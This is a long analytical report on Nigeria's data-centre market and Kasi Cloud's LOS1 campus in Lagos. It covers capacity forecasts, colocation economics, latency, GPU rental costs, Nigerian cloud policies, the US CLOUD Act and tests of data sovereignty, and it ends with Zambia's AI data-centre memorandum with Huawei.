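- Nigeria will reach 218 MW by 2030, according to a forecast reported by Nairametrics (2025).
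- Lagos State is aiming for just over 250 MW by the same year, according to TechCabal's *Lagos wants to triple its data centre capacity by 2030*.

Other estimates of need are also lower than 1.9 GW. Ikechukwu Nnamani, who runs Digital Realty's Nigerian business, told Nairametrics (2024) that a report from some years earlier put the requirement at 600 MW, based on the size of the economy and population. He has also said that Nigeria needs 72 small data centres, at least two in each state. They would total 108 MW at 1.5 MW each, the median for those completed between 2020 and 2024.

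These estimates vary so much partly because need can be measured by population or by economic output. Nigeria has about 2.8 per cent of the world's population, and the same share of the 60,000 MW of data centre capacity that Knight Frank counts worldwide would be about 1.7 GW. The 1.9 GW figure therefore looks like an estimate of what Nigerians would use if they had as much computing per person as the rest of the world. But Nigeria produces only about 0.2 per cent of the world's economic output, and that share of capacity would be 100 to 140 MW. This range is a better guide to what customers can pay for, and Kasi's finished campus could provide roughly half of it.

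### What colocation leaves the customer to buy

A company that rents from Amazon gets servers, storage, databases, security tools and engineers to maintain them, and can stop paying when it no longer needs them. A colocation customer gets none of these. *Building data centers for Africa’s unique market dynamics* (Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues, 2025), an article from the consultancy McKinsey, describes the customer as responsible for running everything on its own servers.

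Kasi therefore needs another company to serve most of the customers it wants to win from foreign clouds. This could be a Nigerian cloud firm that rents racks, fills them with servers and sells computing by the hour. Kasi's competitors need such companies too. Open Access Data Centres found a partner, AI Analytics Intelligence, to offer AI computing from its sites (Whitehead, 2026, *OADC and AI Analytics Intelligence Partner on Locally Hosted AI Compute*). Adil El Youssefi, the chief executive of Africa Data Centres, described his company's business as "providing space and power" (Daily Maverick, 2026, *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa’s AI factories*).

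Most of the cost of computing is hardware. In a worked example for Kenya, Jayaram and colleagues put servers at 60 to 80 per cent of the monthly cost of AI computing, colocation rent at 10 to 20 per cent and electricity at 5 to 15 per cent. For ordinary computing, servers account for 50 to 70 per cent and rent for 25 to 30 per cent. Nigerian firms import servers and pay for them in dollars, so half or more of the money still leaves the country when the computing moves to Lagos.

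Filling Kasi's first hall with Nvidia GPU servers would cost about $163 million, roughly two to three times the likely cost of building the hall. Whoever bought the servers would need those dollars upfront, whereas a company that rents servers abroad pays monthly. NITDA lists import duty on servers and access to foreign exchange among the main obstacles to investment in Nigerian data centres.

### What a full hall would earn

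Operators usually charge for colocation by the kilowatt of power a customer reserves. According to TeleGeography, small customers in late 2021 paid about $400 per kW per month in Singapore and Hong Kong, somewhat less in European cities, and less still in American ones. Large customers normally get a discount.

Lagos operators rarely publish their prices, but an average can be estimated from national revenue. Xalam Analytics' *Nigeria Data Center Market Briefing* (2026) puts Nigeria's commercial data centre revenue at $45 million a year, from 28 MW of live capacity that is about 70 per cent occupied. That comes to about $190 a month per occupied kW. Some of the revenue probably comes from other services, such as network connections, so $150 is a reasonable lower estimate for rent alone.

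| Price per kW per month | 40% occupied | 70% occupied | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $4.0 million | $6.9 million | $9.9 million |
| $190 | $5.0 million | $8.8 million | $12.5 million |

*Estimated yearly rent from Kasi's 5.5 MW hall.*

The rent almost certainly excludes electricity, which Jayaram and colleagues say operators generally charge to customers. A full hall would use about $10.8 million of grid power a year, more than the $9.9 million it would earn in rent. Even if customers pay for power, a hall that cost $50 million to $83 million to build would need five to eight years of full rent to recover that cost, before staff, maintenance and interest.

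An African data centre may also take up to eight years to reach 85 per cent occupancy, according to Aimuengheuwa. If Kasi's first hall filled steadily over those eight years, it would earn about $34 million in rent in that time at $150 per kW, less than the lowest estimate of its construction cost. A large tenant that took most of the hall at once would bring in far more rent over the same period, which is why developers try to sign one before they build.

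Cloud bills cover servers, software and staff as well as rent, so the hall's $9.9 million in rent is not directly comparable with the $850 million spent on foreign cloud services. If rent is 25 to 30 per cent of the cost of ordinary computing, the hall would support computing worth $33 million to $40 million a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of the $850 million. At least half of that would go on servers. About $10 million to $20 million could stay in Nigeria, less whatever Kasi spent on imported generators and cooling equipment or paid to foreign lenders.

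### Distance and delay

Latency is the time a message takes to travel to a computer and back. Light moves through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each 100 km of cable adds about one millisecond (ms) to the round trip. The table shows the resulting times for approximate cable routes from Lagos. Real connections are slower because routers and local networks add delays.

| From Lagos to | Approximate cable length | Shortest round trip |
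|---|---|---|
| Another site in Lagos | 30 km | 0.3 ms |
| Abuja | 750 km | 8 ms |
| Lisbon | 7,000 km | 70 ms |
| Cape Town | 7,000 km | 70 ms |
| Frankfurt | 9,500 km | 95 ms |

These figures agree with Aimuengheuwa's figure of 70 to 100 ms or more for typical connections from Africa to the main cloud regions abroad. In countries with their own cloud region, such as South Africa, the median is 35 to 45 ms.

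Kasi advertises latency below 50 ms for users within Nigeria. That would be a real improvement on hosting in Frankfurt, but any well-connected data centre in Lagos can offer it, since moving a server across the city changes the round trip by only a fraction of a millisecond. Amazon also sells computing from a small site in Lagos, so customers can get low latency while staying with a foreign cloud provider.

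For many AI uses, the extra delay from using a distant data centre hardly matters. A chatbot that takes six seconds to write an answer would finish about 1.5 per cent sooner if it ran in Lagos instead of Frankfurt. Users can also translate documents and analyse last month's sales on servers on another continent.

Short delays matter more in conversation and payments. People usually leave about 200 ms between turns when they talk, so an extra 95 ms makes a voice assistant noticeably slower. A fraud check has to finish while a customer waits at a card terminal. If an AI system in Europe has to look up 50 records in Nigeria one after another, the 95 ms round trips add almost five seconds. Banks that have to keep their records in Nigeria may therefore want to run some of their AI there too.

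### Hyperscalers and local cloud firms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to Nigerian customers, but none appears to have opened a full cloud region in the country. Amazon's nearest is in Cape Town. Its Lagos site, which it calls a Local Zone, offers computing, storage and databases, and since 2023 companies have been able to connect privately to Amazon's network through Rack Centre, The Guardian Nigeria reports. Amazon has since upgraded that link to 100 gigabits per second.

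Amazon's presence is good evidence of demand in Lagos, but it also shows that a hyperscaler can serve the city without taking a building like LOS1. Jayaram and colleagues expect hyperscalers in Africa to rent space more often than they build large campuses, and name Lagos among the few cities where demand could justify a full cloud region. Xalam Analytics expects a public cloud region in Nigeria. If one comes, Kasi would have to compete to host it, and might win only part of it, because cloud companies usually spread a region over several separate sites.

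The fall of the naira has helped local providers. A cloud service priced at $1,000 cost ₦471,000 in early 2023 and about ₦1.53 million in June 2025, according to BusinessDay. Most Nigerian companies earn naira, so their bills for the same service more than tripled. TechCabal (2024) reported that local cloud firms were considering discounts to win these customers.

MTN promised prices 15 to 20 per cent below those of international clouds, and set them in naira. Amazon began accepting naira in January 2025, but Saint-Nwafor pointed out that paying in naira does not protect customers if their bills still rise with the dollar. Ebun Okunbajo, former chief executive of the payroll company Bento, said Bento had moved to the Nigerian provider Nobus for ₦4.9 million a year, when its Amazon bill was about to reach ₦6 million a month. Some of that 93 per cent saving may come from buying fewer services,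 and Bento kept some of its systems on Amazon.

Pricing in naira moves the currency risk from customers to the provider. MTN spent $20 million on its cloud service and about $100 million on the first phase of the data centre that hosts it. If the naira falls again, a local provider will have to replace its servers at the new exchange rate and either raise its prices or accept a loss.

Some demand will come from the January 2027 deadline for bank and payment records, but the national cloud policy does not require companies to keep all commercial data in Nigeria, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria targets $750m cloud investment*. Kasi will have to compete on price and service for most other companies' business.

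### How full African data centres are

Estimates of occupancy vary because researchers divide use by different measures of capacity. In Nigeria, Xalam Analytics counts 28 MW of space that customers have leased or could lease immediately, close to Agogbua's figure and about half of TechCabal's. At 70 per cent occupancy, customers use about 20 MW, a quarter of the 80 MW the same buildings could provide if their owners equipped every floor.

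Data centre capacity is also underused in much of the rest of Africa. Aimuengheuwa reports that customers fully use only about a third of built capacity outside South Africa, compared with 74 per cent in South Africa. bne IntelliNews' *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* puts South African use higher, at more than 83 per cent. Jayaram and colleagues found usage rates as low as about 40 per cent on the continent, against averages of 70 to 80 per cent elsewhere.

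Developers are adding data centre capacity in Nigeria faster than customers are taking it. Xalam Analytics counted 45 MW under construction in January 2026 and warned of possible oversupply. If all of it opened with no new customers, occupancy would fall from 70 to 27 per cent.

The firm also expects the market to grow by 28 per cent a year until 2030. If the capacity in use grew at that rate, customers would take another 5.5 MW in the first year, the size of Kasi's first hall, and use about 67 MW in total by 2030. Kasi's campus alone could provide 62 to 69 MW from its planned 100 MW supply. The campus could fill by 2030 only if Kasi took nearly the whole market or brought in customers outside the forecast, such as a large AI company or businesses from neighbouring countries.

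### Demand for GPUs and what they cost to rent

AI could bring such customers. Raxio, which operates data centres in several African countries, reports that AI workloads have increased demand sixfold (Whitehead, 2026, *Raxio Data Centres Cross $380M Committed Capital*). But African data centres hosted few GPUs until recently, so even a sixfold increase may not amount to many megawatts.

Unlike Kasi, Cassava Technologies, the parent of Africa Data Centres, has arranged for GPUs as well as space. Under a deal with Nvidia, it is installing thousands of them in its subsidiary's buildings and selling time on them. Customers can use the GPUs without importing a server or signing a colocation lease, so the service is much closer to a replacement for foreign cloud than empty data centre space is.

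Renting GPUs locally can be expensive. Daily Maverick reports a price of about $10 an hour for Nvidia chips in South Africa, without naming the model. In 2025 many American cloud firms charged roughly $2 to $4 an hour for Nvidia's H100. At those prices, a start-up that needed eight GPUs for 100 hours would pay about $8,000 in South Africa and about $1,600 to $3,200 if it rented from an American firm.

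Building and electricity costs in Africa do not necessarily explain the gap. A $500,000 server with eight GPUs costs about $1.43 per GPU-hour when spread over five years. Colocation at $150 per kW adds about 43 cents and Lagos grid power about 47 cents, for a total of $2.33. This excludes staff, interest and import duty, but is well below $10.

Idle time makes a bigger difference. If customers rented each GPU for only a quarter of the day, those hours would have to cover the server and the rent, raising the cost to almost $8 per hour sold. A local GPU service therefore needs steady customers to offer low prices, but many will wait for those prices before they move.

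In a Zindi survey that the United Nations Development Programme publicised in 2024, only about 5 per cent of African AI practitioners had the computing power they needed. Zindi runs data science competitions, and its members include many students and people working alone, so the result probably reflects what they can afford more than where the nearest GPUs are. A developer who cannot afford a GPU in Virginia at $3 an hour gains nothing from one in Lagos at $10. Governments or universities could help by paying for GPU time, at home or abroad.

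### The case for buying compute abroad

For many companies, foreign cloud is the better product. allAfrica reports that Nigerian firms choose it for its scale, reliability and range of services. Marketing Edge reports that Nigeria's financial technology companies grew quickly because they could rent capacity immediately instead of waiting for it to be built. Renting abroad also leaves the risk of unused data halls and outdated chips with Amazon or Microsoft. A country short of capital could reasonably spend its money on power lines or schools and buy computing from the cheapest provider.

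Marketing Edge argues that this growth depends on infrastructure Nigerians do not control, and that engineers in Nigeria do not learn to build what their employers always rent. The fall of the naira illustrated the first point. Foreign data centres can also be hit in war, as when drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, according to The Guardian Nigeria. But Temitope Osunrinde, who heads the industry group Africa Hyperscalers, told the newspaper that Nigerian companies probably keep little of their data in the Gulf, and that large clouds normally hold copies in several places. A company that moved everything from such a cloud into one building in Lekki would be more exposed to a single failure.

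The reply is most convincing for systems that run all day, such as a bank's customer records or a payroll service, because their owners can keep rented servers busy, they earn naira, and undersea cable breaks disrupt their services. It is least convincing for a start-up that needs many GPUs for a week to train a model and then none for months. Kasi's most likely early customers are therefore banks, telecoms companies and Nigerian cloud firms, whose work mostly runs on ordinary servers.

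## What makes a data centre "sovereign"

LOS1 could give Nigerian customers more control over their data than a server abroad would, but the degree of control depends mainly on who runs the computers inside it. Kasi's claim to offer "sovereign" infrastructure relies largely on the building's location, and Nigeria's technology regulator doesn't accept location alone as proof. Any tenant will still depend on foreign suppliers for chips and much of its software.

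### Five kinds of control

People who call a data centre sovereign may mean any of five things:

1. Location: the data is on machines in the country.
2. Law: only the country's own courts and government can order someone to hand over the data or stop the service.
3. Ownership: citizens or the state own the building.
4. Operation: local people run the computers and software, and hold the administrator passwords and encryption keys.
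5. Supply: no foreign company or government can cut off chips, spare parts or software updates.

Location is the easiest part of sovereignty to check. Data residency means that data is stored in a given country, while data localisation is a legal duty to store or process it there. Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* gives the example of a company that hosts its customer data in Nigeria and keeps encrypted backups overseas. Its data is resident in Nigeria, but the backups might break a strict localisation rule.

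Control over software can matter more than location. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Recent research on AI infrastructure also treats operation and supply as more important than location. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty in practical terms as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging sovereignty by where data is located can overestimate a country's control, which also depends on ownership and supply chains.

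Few countries could pass all five tests. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) therefore treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. It uses a framework by Singh and Sengupta that divides sovereign AI into data, computing, models and rules, and a data centre contributes directly only to data and computing.

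Agogbua told BusinessDay that African languages and perspectives could be lost if only people in San Francisco, Munich or Shanghai build AI models. A data centre in Lagos would not by itself prevent this. It could give Nigerian developers somewhere to train models, but they would also need GPUs, money and text in Nigerian languages. Foreign companies could also rent capacity at LOS1 to run models they had built elsewhere.

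Sovereignty also depends on a country having computing capacity to control. Researchers who counted the GPUs available from public clouds divided countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that mainly runs it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. An AI-capable hall without GPUs would not move Nigeria to a different group.

### Nigeria's cloud policies

Nigeria has no general law requiring companies to keep data in the country. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* created a commission to regulate the processing of personal information. According to Chambers, the Act lets companies send personal data abroad if it stays properly protected, for example through a contract with the recipient.

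In May 2026, Kasi cited the *National Cloud Policy 2025* (2025), written by NITDA, the federal technology regulator. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy later issued a separate policy, the National Digital Cloud Policy, which it announced on 17 August 2026 in *Federal Government Unveils National Digital Cloud Policy to Drive Investment, Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

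NITDA's 2025 policy may never have taken full effect. Its text says it supersedes Nigeria's 2019 cloud policy. But according to *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Templars, the ministry's policy also replaces the 2019 one, which would have been unnecessary if the 2025 policy had already done so. NITDA also left the 2025 policy out of its August 2026 list of earlier policies, which goes straight from 2019 to a new guideline.

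NITDA's *National Cloud Computing Guideline 2026* (2026), which the agency approved on 4 August, repeats much of the 2025 text almost word for word. Nigeria therefore has two current cloud documents, one from the ministry and one from its regulator. Both sort data into four levels of sensitivity.

| Level | NITDA's guideline | The ministry's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, classified | Only in Nigeria | Only in Nigeria, with local processing and government-controlled encryption keys |
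| 3, highly sensitive | Mainly in Nigeria, with some transfers of sensitive personal data allowed | Stored in Nigeria, with processing allowed in approved environments |
| 2, sensitive | In Nigeria by default | Partly abroad if NITDA authorises it |
| 1, open | Anywhere that meets security standards | Anywhere |

Level 4 includes military intelligence, and level 1 includes published reports. The two documents differ on some of the data in between. For example, health records are at level 2 in the guideline but at level 3 in the ministry's policy.

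The guideline is also inconsistent about hosting level 2 data abroad. One passage requires NITDA's authorisation first, while another allows it with a person's consent or another lawful basis and does not mention authorisation. A hospital or a small company could not be sure which rule to follow.

The levels in the ministry's policy apply only to "sovereign data". This is data that the federal government produces, or data produced under federal regulation that the government has designated as sovereign. An agency that wants this status for its data has to show that no less restrictive measure would protect the national interest. Other commercial data can move freely, subject to the Data Protection Act and industry-specific rules.

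NITDA's guideline says that regulated financial institutions must host, process and store all their financial data "primarily" in Nigeria, but it does not define "primarily". The ministry sets NITDA's policy direction, but its own policy appears to have no equivalent rule.

Kasi Cloud's release overstated the 2025 policy by saying that it "mandates in-country hosting for sensitive government and financial data". That was broadly right for sensitive government records and for financial market information important to the nation. But the policy put personal financial information at level 2, which could go abroad with consent or another legal basis. The rules came closer to Kasi's description only after its ceremony.

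The ministry's policy also sets a target of $250 million in private investment within 12 months, rising to $750 million within 24. At the industry's building costs, $750 million would pay for 50 to 83 MW of data centres, less than the planned capacity of Kasi's campus. The ministry's announcement names no investors, but the government plans to pool its ministries' demand for cloud services and buy from registered providers, which would give developers a customer.

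### Whether the rules are binding

The clearest duty to keep data in Nigeria comes from a Central Bank of Nigeria circular, *Introduction of Market Structure Requirements, Data Localisation, Ultimate Beneficial Ownership Disclosure* (2026). From 1 January 2027, banks, mobile money operators and other payment companies must store and manage in Nigeria the payment transaction data generated there. The central bank licenses these companies, so it can penalise those that do not comply.

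The circular covers payment transactions but not a bank's other data, such as email and marketing files. It does not specify whether a bank may keep a second copy abroad, and it does not define "managed". If a software supplier's engineers in India maintain a database in Lagos, the data is stored in Nigeria, but it is less clear that the bank manages it there.

NITDA describes its guideline as mandatory for federal institutions and for the cloud and data centre companies that serve them. The cover gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date, but clause 5 leaves the date to NITDA. If the guideline conflicts with a Nigerian statute, the statute prevails.

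The penalties look weak for a large company. NITDA treats a breach of the guideline as a violation of the NITDA Act of 2007, which created the agency. The Act's fine for a first offence is ₦200,000, less than $200, although a court can also impose up to a year in prison. The 2025 policy listed administrative fines among NITDA's sanctions, but the 2026 guideline refers only to administrative "measures". Suspension from the government's buying platform would probably be a bigger threat, because federal institutions may not buy cloud services from unlisted companies.

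The ministry's policy took effect immediately, except for the part on sovereign data. Templars reports that this part needs the president's approval, as does each decision to place data at level 3 or 4. Until the president approves it, the ministry's hosting rules are only what the government intends to require.

### How the US CLOUD Act applies abroad

The US government can sometimes obtain data stored in Nigeria without asking a Nigerian court. The US Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in 2018 after Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not cover emails it kept in Ireland. The Act requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

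Suppose US prosecutors investigating a fraud wanted files that a Nigerian company stored in Lagos with an American cloud provider. They would ask a US judge for a warrant, and would normally have to show probable cause that the files contained evidence of a crime. They would then serve the warrant on the provider in the United States. If the provider's staff could retrieve the files from there, it could not refuse on the grounds that the servers were in Nigeria.

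The Act does not give US agencies a standing right to search foreign data centres, and does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' files. Providers can object that a warrant conflicts with foreign law. But the Act's procedure for such objections covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Nigeria does not appear to have one, so a provider would have to rely on US courts' general willingness to consider foreign law.

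Nigeria's regulator, NITDA, says foreign governments may get access to sovereign data only under the Data Protection Act and through formal treaties or similar diplomatic channels. Nigeria and the United States have had a treaty for exchanging evidence in criminal cases since 2003. If US prosecutors used an American order to get sovereign data directly from an American provider, the company might have to break either that order or the Nigerian rule.

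Nigeria also claims some authority beyond its borders. In the 2025 policy, NITDA says the Data Protection Act applies to any entity that processes Nigerian citizens' personal data. Nigeria and the United States differ mainly in enforcement. US courts can put far more pressure on the largest cloud companies because those companies have their headquarters, executives and most valuable assets in the United States.

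### How LOS1 performs on the five tests

LOS1 passes the location test for any data that tenants keep there, because it is in Lagos and Nigerian police or regulators with legal authority can go to the building.

Whether US courts could obtain data held in Kasi's data centre depends mostly on the tenants. Kasi has an office in Reston, Virginia, which could give US courts some jurisdiction over the company. But a colocation landlord normally cannot read its tenants' files, so a US order to Kasi would be unlikely to produce them. Kasi would be more exposed to such orders if it sold storage or computing itself, because it would then control customers' data.

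Ownership is mixed, since both NSIA and American partners have invested. Kasi does not appear to have published each shareholder's stake, so outsiders cannot tell whether Nigerians hold a majority of the votes. NSIA may have more influence as a lender than as a shareholder, but the loan's terms are not public either. The CLOUD Act depends on control over the data, so American shareholders alone do not bring a tenant's data under it.

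The state's investment could help Kasi win government business. In federal purchasing, NITDA gives preference to Nigerian cloud providers and counts any provider with government investment as Nigerian. Kasi would first have to sell cloud services and obtain NITDA's certification. The ministry's policy is more open to foreign companies because its hosting rules depend on the type of data, not the provider's nationality.

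Kasi does better on operation, at least for the building. Agogbua told BusinessDay that foreign companies design and build most data centres in Africa, and that Kasi set up an academy to train local engineers. The company says its own engineers handled major parts of the final design and installation, with help from international consultants. Local engineers who understand the power and cooling systems can repair them without waiting for a foreign contractor, but they do not control the tenants' computers.

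LOS1, like almost every other data centre, depends on foreign suppliers. Nvidia designs the GPUs in the United States, and a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Nigeria, but it withdrew the rule that May, before the caps took effect. If the US banned exports in future, GPUs already in Lagos would keep working, but their owners could not easily replace or add to them, and might lose software updates.

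Kasi Cloud calls LOS1 a "sovereign cloud and AI infrastructure option". Location, ownership and a company's own description are not enough to qualify as sovereign under NITDA's 2026 guideline, which also requires Nigerian legal and operational control, security, openness to audits, and plans to keep services running. Kasi does not appear to have announced that LOS1 meets these requirements, so for now it is more accurate to call it a data centre in Nigeria that could host sovereign services.

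### Three customers compared

Control can vary widely within the same building. The table compares a Nigerian bank that owns its servers at LOS1, an American cloud company that rents a floor there, and a Nigerian cloud company that stores its customers' data in Europe.

| Test | Nigerian bank at LOS1 | American cloud company at LOS1 | Nigerian cloud company in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Nigeria | Nigeria, unless copies go abroad | Europe |
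| Courts with the most direct power over it | Nigerian | Nigerian and American | Nigerian and European |
| Owner of the building | Kasi | Kasi | Usually a foreign company |
| Operator of the computers | The bank and its suppliers | The American company | The Nigerian company |
| Source of chips and most software | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |

The bank has the most control because its own staff can hold the passwords and keys, and it can move its servers to another data centre if it has a dispute with Kasi. It would probably satisfy the central bank's rule if it also managed its payment systems from Nigeria. But it would still need foreign companies to update its databases and banking software. A bank with branches or subsidiaries in the United States could also receive orders from American courts.

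The American cloud company would give Nigerian customers faster response times and many more services than a small local provider could offer. Their data would be stored in Nigeria, but US prosecutors could still use the CLOUD Act to demand it. The provider could also suspend customers to comply with US sanctions, even if Nigeria objected.

Encryption would reduce the legal risk. If a Nigerian customer encrypted its files and kept the keys, the provider could hand over only unreadable data. This works well for backups and archives. It is harder for a payment system or an AI model, because computers usually have to decrypt data to process it, and whoever runs them may then be able to see it.

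The Nigerian company storing data in Europe fails the location test, but Nigerian authorities may find it easier to deal with than the American company in Lagos. A Nigerian court can order the company's directors to produce the data, and its staff can retrieve it over the network. European authorities could also seize the servers or order the data centre's owner to disconnect them. If the company rented those servers from Amazon or Microsoft, American law could apply as well.

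This arrangement would be legal for most commercial data, such as a Nigerian retailer's stock records. It would not be suitable for classified government records or, from January 2027, for the main store of a bank's payment transactions.

### Legal enforcement and cable failures

Supporters of local hosting argue that Nigerian authorities can enforce the law more easily when data is stored in Nigeria. A court can send officials to a building in Lagos, and a regulator can inspect the machines. If a foreign company with no Nigerian office holds the data abroad, investigators may have to make a treaty request and wait months for an answer.

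Local storage matters less when Nigeria already regulates the company. The central bank can order a licensed bank to produce its records wherever they are, much as a US court can order Microsoft to produce emails from Ireland. Local storage helps most when a company refuses to cooperate, goes bankrupt or has no staff in the country.

ITPulse quotes Inuwa, the head of NITDA, as saying that Nigerians generate data but do not control how others store, process or make money from it. Moving the servers to Nigeria would address only part of that complaint. A foreign social network could keep its users' data in Lagos and still decide how to use it for advertising. Privacy and competition law would give Nigeria more control over how companies use data than a local hosting rule would.

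Local hosting can also keep services working when undersea cables fail. On 14 March 2024, damage off Côte d'Ivoire cut WACS, MainOne, ACE and SAT-3, four of the main cables serving West Africa. Internet access slowed or failed in several countries, and Nigerian banks and telecoms companies reported disruption. Operators moved traffic to other cables, including Google's Equiano, but repairs took weeks.

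If a bank's servers and its customers are both in Nigeria, a payment can travel between them over land without using any of those cables. But an app hosted in Lagos will still stop working when the cables fail if it checks passwords in Ireland or uses an AI model in Virginia to approve each transaction. A company has to find and replace these foreign connections before local hosting protects it.

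Kasi's position near the landing stations would not have prevented the 2024 failure, because the damage was hundreds of kilometres away. Access to several cables would have helped more. Kasi Cloud lists six cable systems near its campus, including Equiano and the newer 2Africa, so tenants that bought capacity on more than one could switch between them. Companies that host abroad can do the same.

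Relying on a single building in Lekki is also risky, so many companies would be safest keeping one copy of their data in Lagos and another far away. A localisation rule that banned foreign copies would force them to pay for a second Nigerian site, preferably outside Lagos, where far fewer data centres are available.

### The case against mandates

Localisation rules can raise costs when the cheapest provider is abroad. Nigerian prices are not always higher, but GPUs reportedly cost much more to rent in South Africa than from American firms. A start-up that had to train its model on local machines could pay far more for the same work, or be unable to find enough GPUs.

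Local providers also generally offer fewer ready-made databases, security tools and AI services than the large foreign clouds. Companies can build some of these themselves if they have skilled engineers.

Supporters of mandates reply that local providers will not invest in better services without guaranteed customers. The ministry is trying to create that demand through government spending instead, while leaving private companies free to choose their providers. This puts less of the cost on small businesses, but it could still be expensive for taxpayers if ministries have to buy from local providers that charge more or perform worse.

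Nigerians also have reason to worry about their own government, since storing data in Nigeria can protect it from foreign agencies but make it easier for Nigerian ones to reach. In June 2021 the federal government suspended Twitter for seven months, and a West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. The case involved blocking a service rather than seizing data, but it shows that officials have exceeded their legal powers over technology companies.

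NITDA's guideline provides some protection against misuse by barring federal institutions from using each other's data without legal authority. For sensitive requests outside an existing agreement, an agency needs a court order or "other lawful authorisation". This is looser than the 2025 policy, which required a court order or explicit permission in a statute. The safeguard covers only data held by federal institutions, so a private company would have to rely on other laws and the courts.

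Foreign hosting gives a company limited protection from the Nigerian government if its administrators live in Lagos, because officials can order or pressure them to log in to a server in Frankfurt. The server's location matters much more for a news site or campaign group whose administrators live abroad, because Nigerian officials could seize servers in Lagos but would need foreign help to reach servers in Europe.

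## Zambia's memorandum with Huawei on a national AI data centre

Zambia and Huawei have agreed to study a national AI data centre and possibly invest in it together. Neither side appears to have published the memorandum, and by early December 2026 neither seems to have announced a site, size, cost, chip type or opening date. Zambia previously bought a national data centre from Huawei with a Chinese loan, but cancelled the loan for a larger second phase after defaulting on its foreign debt.

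### What the two sides agreed

Reports of the signing differ on what the parties agreed to do about the data centre. ITWeb Africa reports the narrowest account, from Percy Chinyama, whose Smart Zambia Institute signed for the government. He listed a "joint feasibility study" among the main terms. Vice-President Nalumango's office announced that the two parties would co-invest in building the centre, according to Biometric Update, and Lusaka Times also reports co-investment. *SMART Zambia and Huawei support AI data centre development* (Developing Telecoms, 2026) and *SMART Zambia and Huawei Launch AI Data Centre Initiative* (Wolfenden, 2026) use the vaguer phrase "jointly support the development".

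All of these could be true if the study comes first and the investment depends on its result. Chinyama's version is probably closest to the text, because his institute signed it and nobody has announced how much either side would invest. It would also explain the missing details, since a feasibility study is supposed to work out how much computing the ministries need, where there is enough power and fibre, what the building would cost and who would pay. The drawback of a joint study is that Huawei would help decide whether Zambia needs something Huawei sells.

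The other terms could take effect sooner. Huawei is to help put AI services into all 25 ministries, and Chinyama told the congress that Huawei's cloud and AI infrastructure "will be integrated within Zambia's government digital ecosystem", according to Zambia Monitor. This doesn't have to wait for a new building, because Huawei has run a cloud region in Johannesburg since 2019 and Zambia already has a smaller national data centre. But Zambia's Data Protection Act of 2021 generally requires organisations to keep personal data on servers in the country, which limits what ministries could run from South Africa.

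Huawei has also promised to train 5,000 people by 2028, or about 160 a month. Most reports describe them as technology professionals, while Biometric Update calls them young Zambians. Huawei's certificates have three levels (associate, professional and expert), according to a TechAfrica News (2026) report on the company's separate training agreement with Zambia's association of technology professionals. Unless the memorandum sets a minimum level, someone who passes an introductory course could count towards the target as much as an expert.

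Several reports mention the data centre alongside the Digital Zambia Acceleration Project, which has a $100 million World Bank loan. That project is to lay 2,000 km of fibre, connect 500 public institutions and issue four million digital identities by 2031. None of the reports describes any of the loan as funding for the AI data centre.

The memorandum is at least the third agreement between Huawei and Zambia in three years. TechTrends' *Zambian Government Signs MoU with Huawei to Promote Digital Transformation* describes a September 2023 agreement on digital infrastructure, renewable energy and innovation. In July 2024 Huawei signed another to equip 100 "smart villages" with internet access, solar power and telemedicine, according to Telecoms Chamber's *Zambia Partners with Huawei to Bring AI and Cloud Services Into Government* (2026).

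### What would make the centre "national"

A data centre could be called national because the state owns it, public employees run it, or it serves the whole government. This one would mainly serve the 25 ministries, but Zambia has not said who would own or run it.

| | Kasi's LOS1 | Zambia's first national data centre | Planned national AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Private investors and NSIA | The Zambian state | Not announced |
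| Who runs the building | Kasi | The telecoms regulator, ZICTA | Not announced |
| Who runs the computers | Mostly the tenants | ZICTA, reportedly with Huawei staff | Not announced |
| Intended users | Businesses, banks and public agencies | Government and paying companies | Mainly 25 ministries |
| Source of money | Shares and loans | Chinese state loan | "Co-investment", no amounts given |

Kasi has to attract tenants who pay enough rent to cover its costs. A government data centre can stay open without commercial customers, but taxpayers then pay for any capacity the ministries don't use. AI chips make this risk worse because they lose value quickly as new generations appear.

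Co-investment could make Huawei a part-owner. Zambia has tried a similar arrangement in broadcasting, which *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) describes from interviews in Lusaka between 2017 and 2023. In 2016 the state broadcaster and the Chinese company StarTimes set up a joint venture, TopStar, as part of a $273 million move to digital television, which gave StarTimes a role in running the network as well as building it. In 2019 Zambia deported TopStar's Chinese chief executive, officially for abusive language, but Li's interviewees said the main reason was that officials found the executive too assertive. The government was able to remove a manager it disliked, but it would have done better to settle who was in charge before signing.

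The Smart Zambia Institute may not make the final decisions on the AI centre. According to the OECD, which tracks national AI policies, Zambia's AI strategy makes the Ministry of Technology and Science responsible for overall coordination, with guidance from a National AI Council.

### The first data centre Huawei built

Huawei signed a contract with the Zambian government in January 2015 for the first phase of the Smart Zambia programme. In March the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank that finances Chinese exports and overseas projects, lent Zambia the full price of $65.47 million on concessional terms (cheaper than a commercial loan). These figures come from AidData's *China Eximbank provides $65.4 million loan for Phase I of Smart Zambia*, part of an American university research group's database of Chinese lending.

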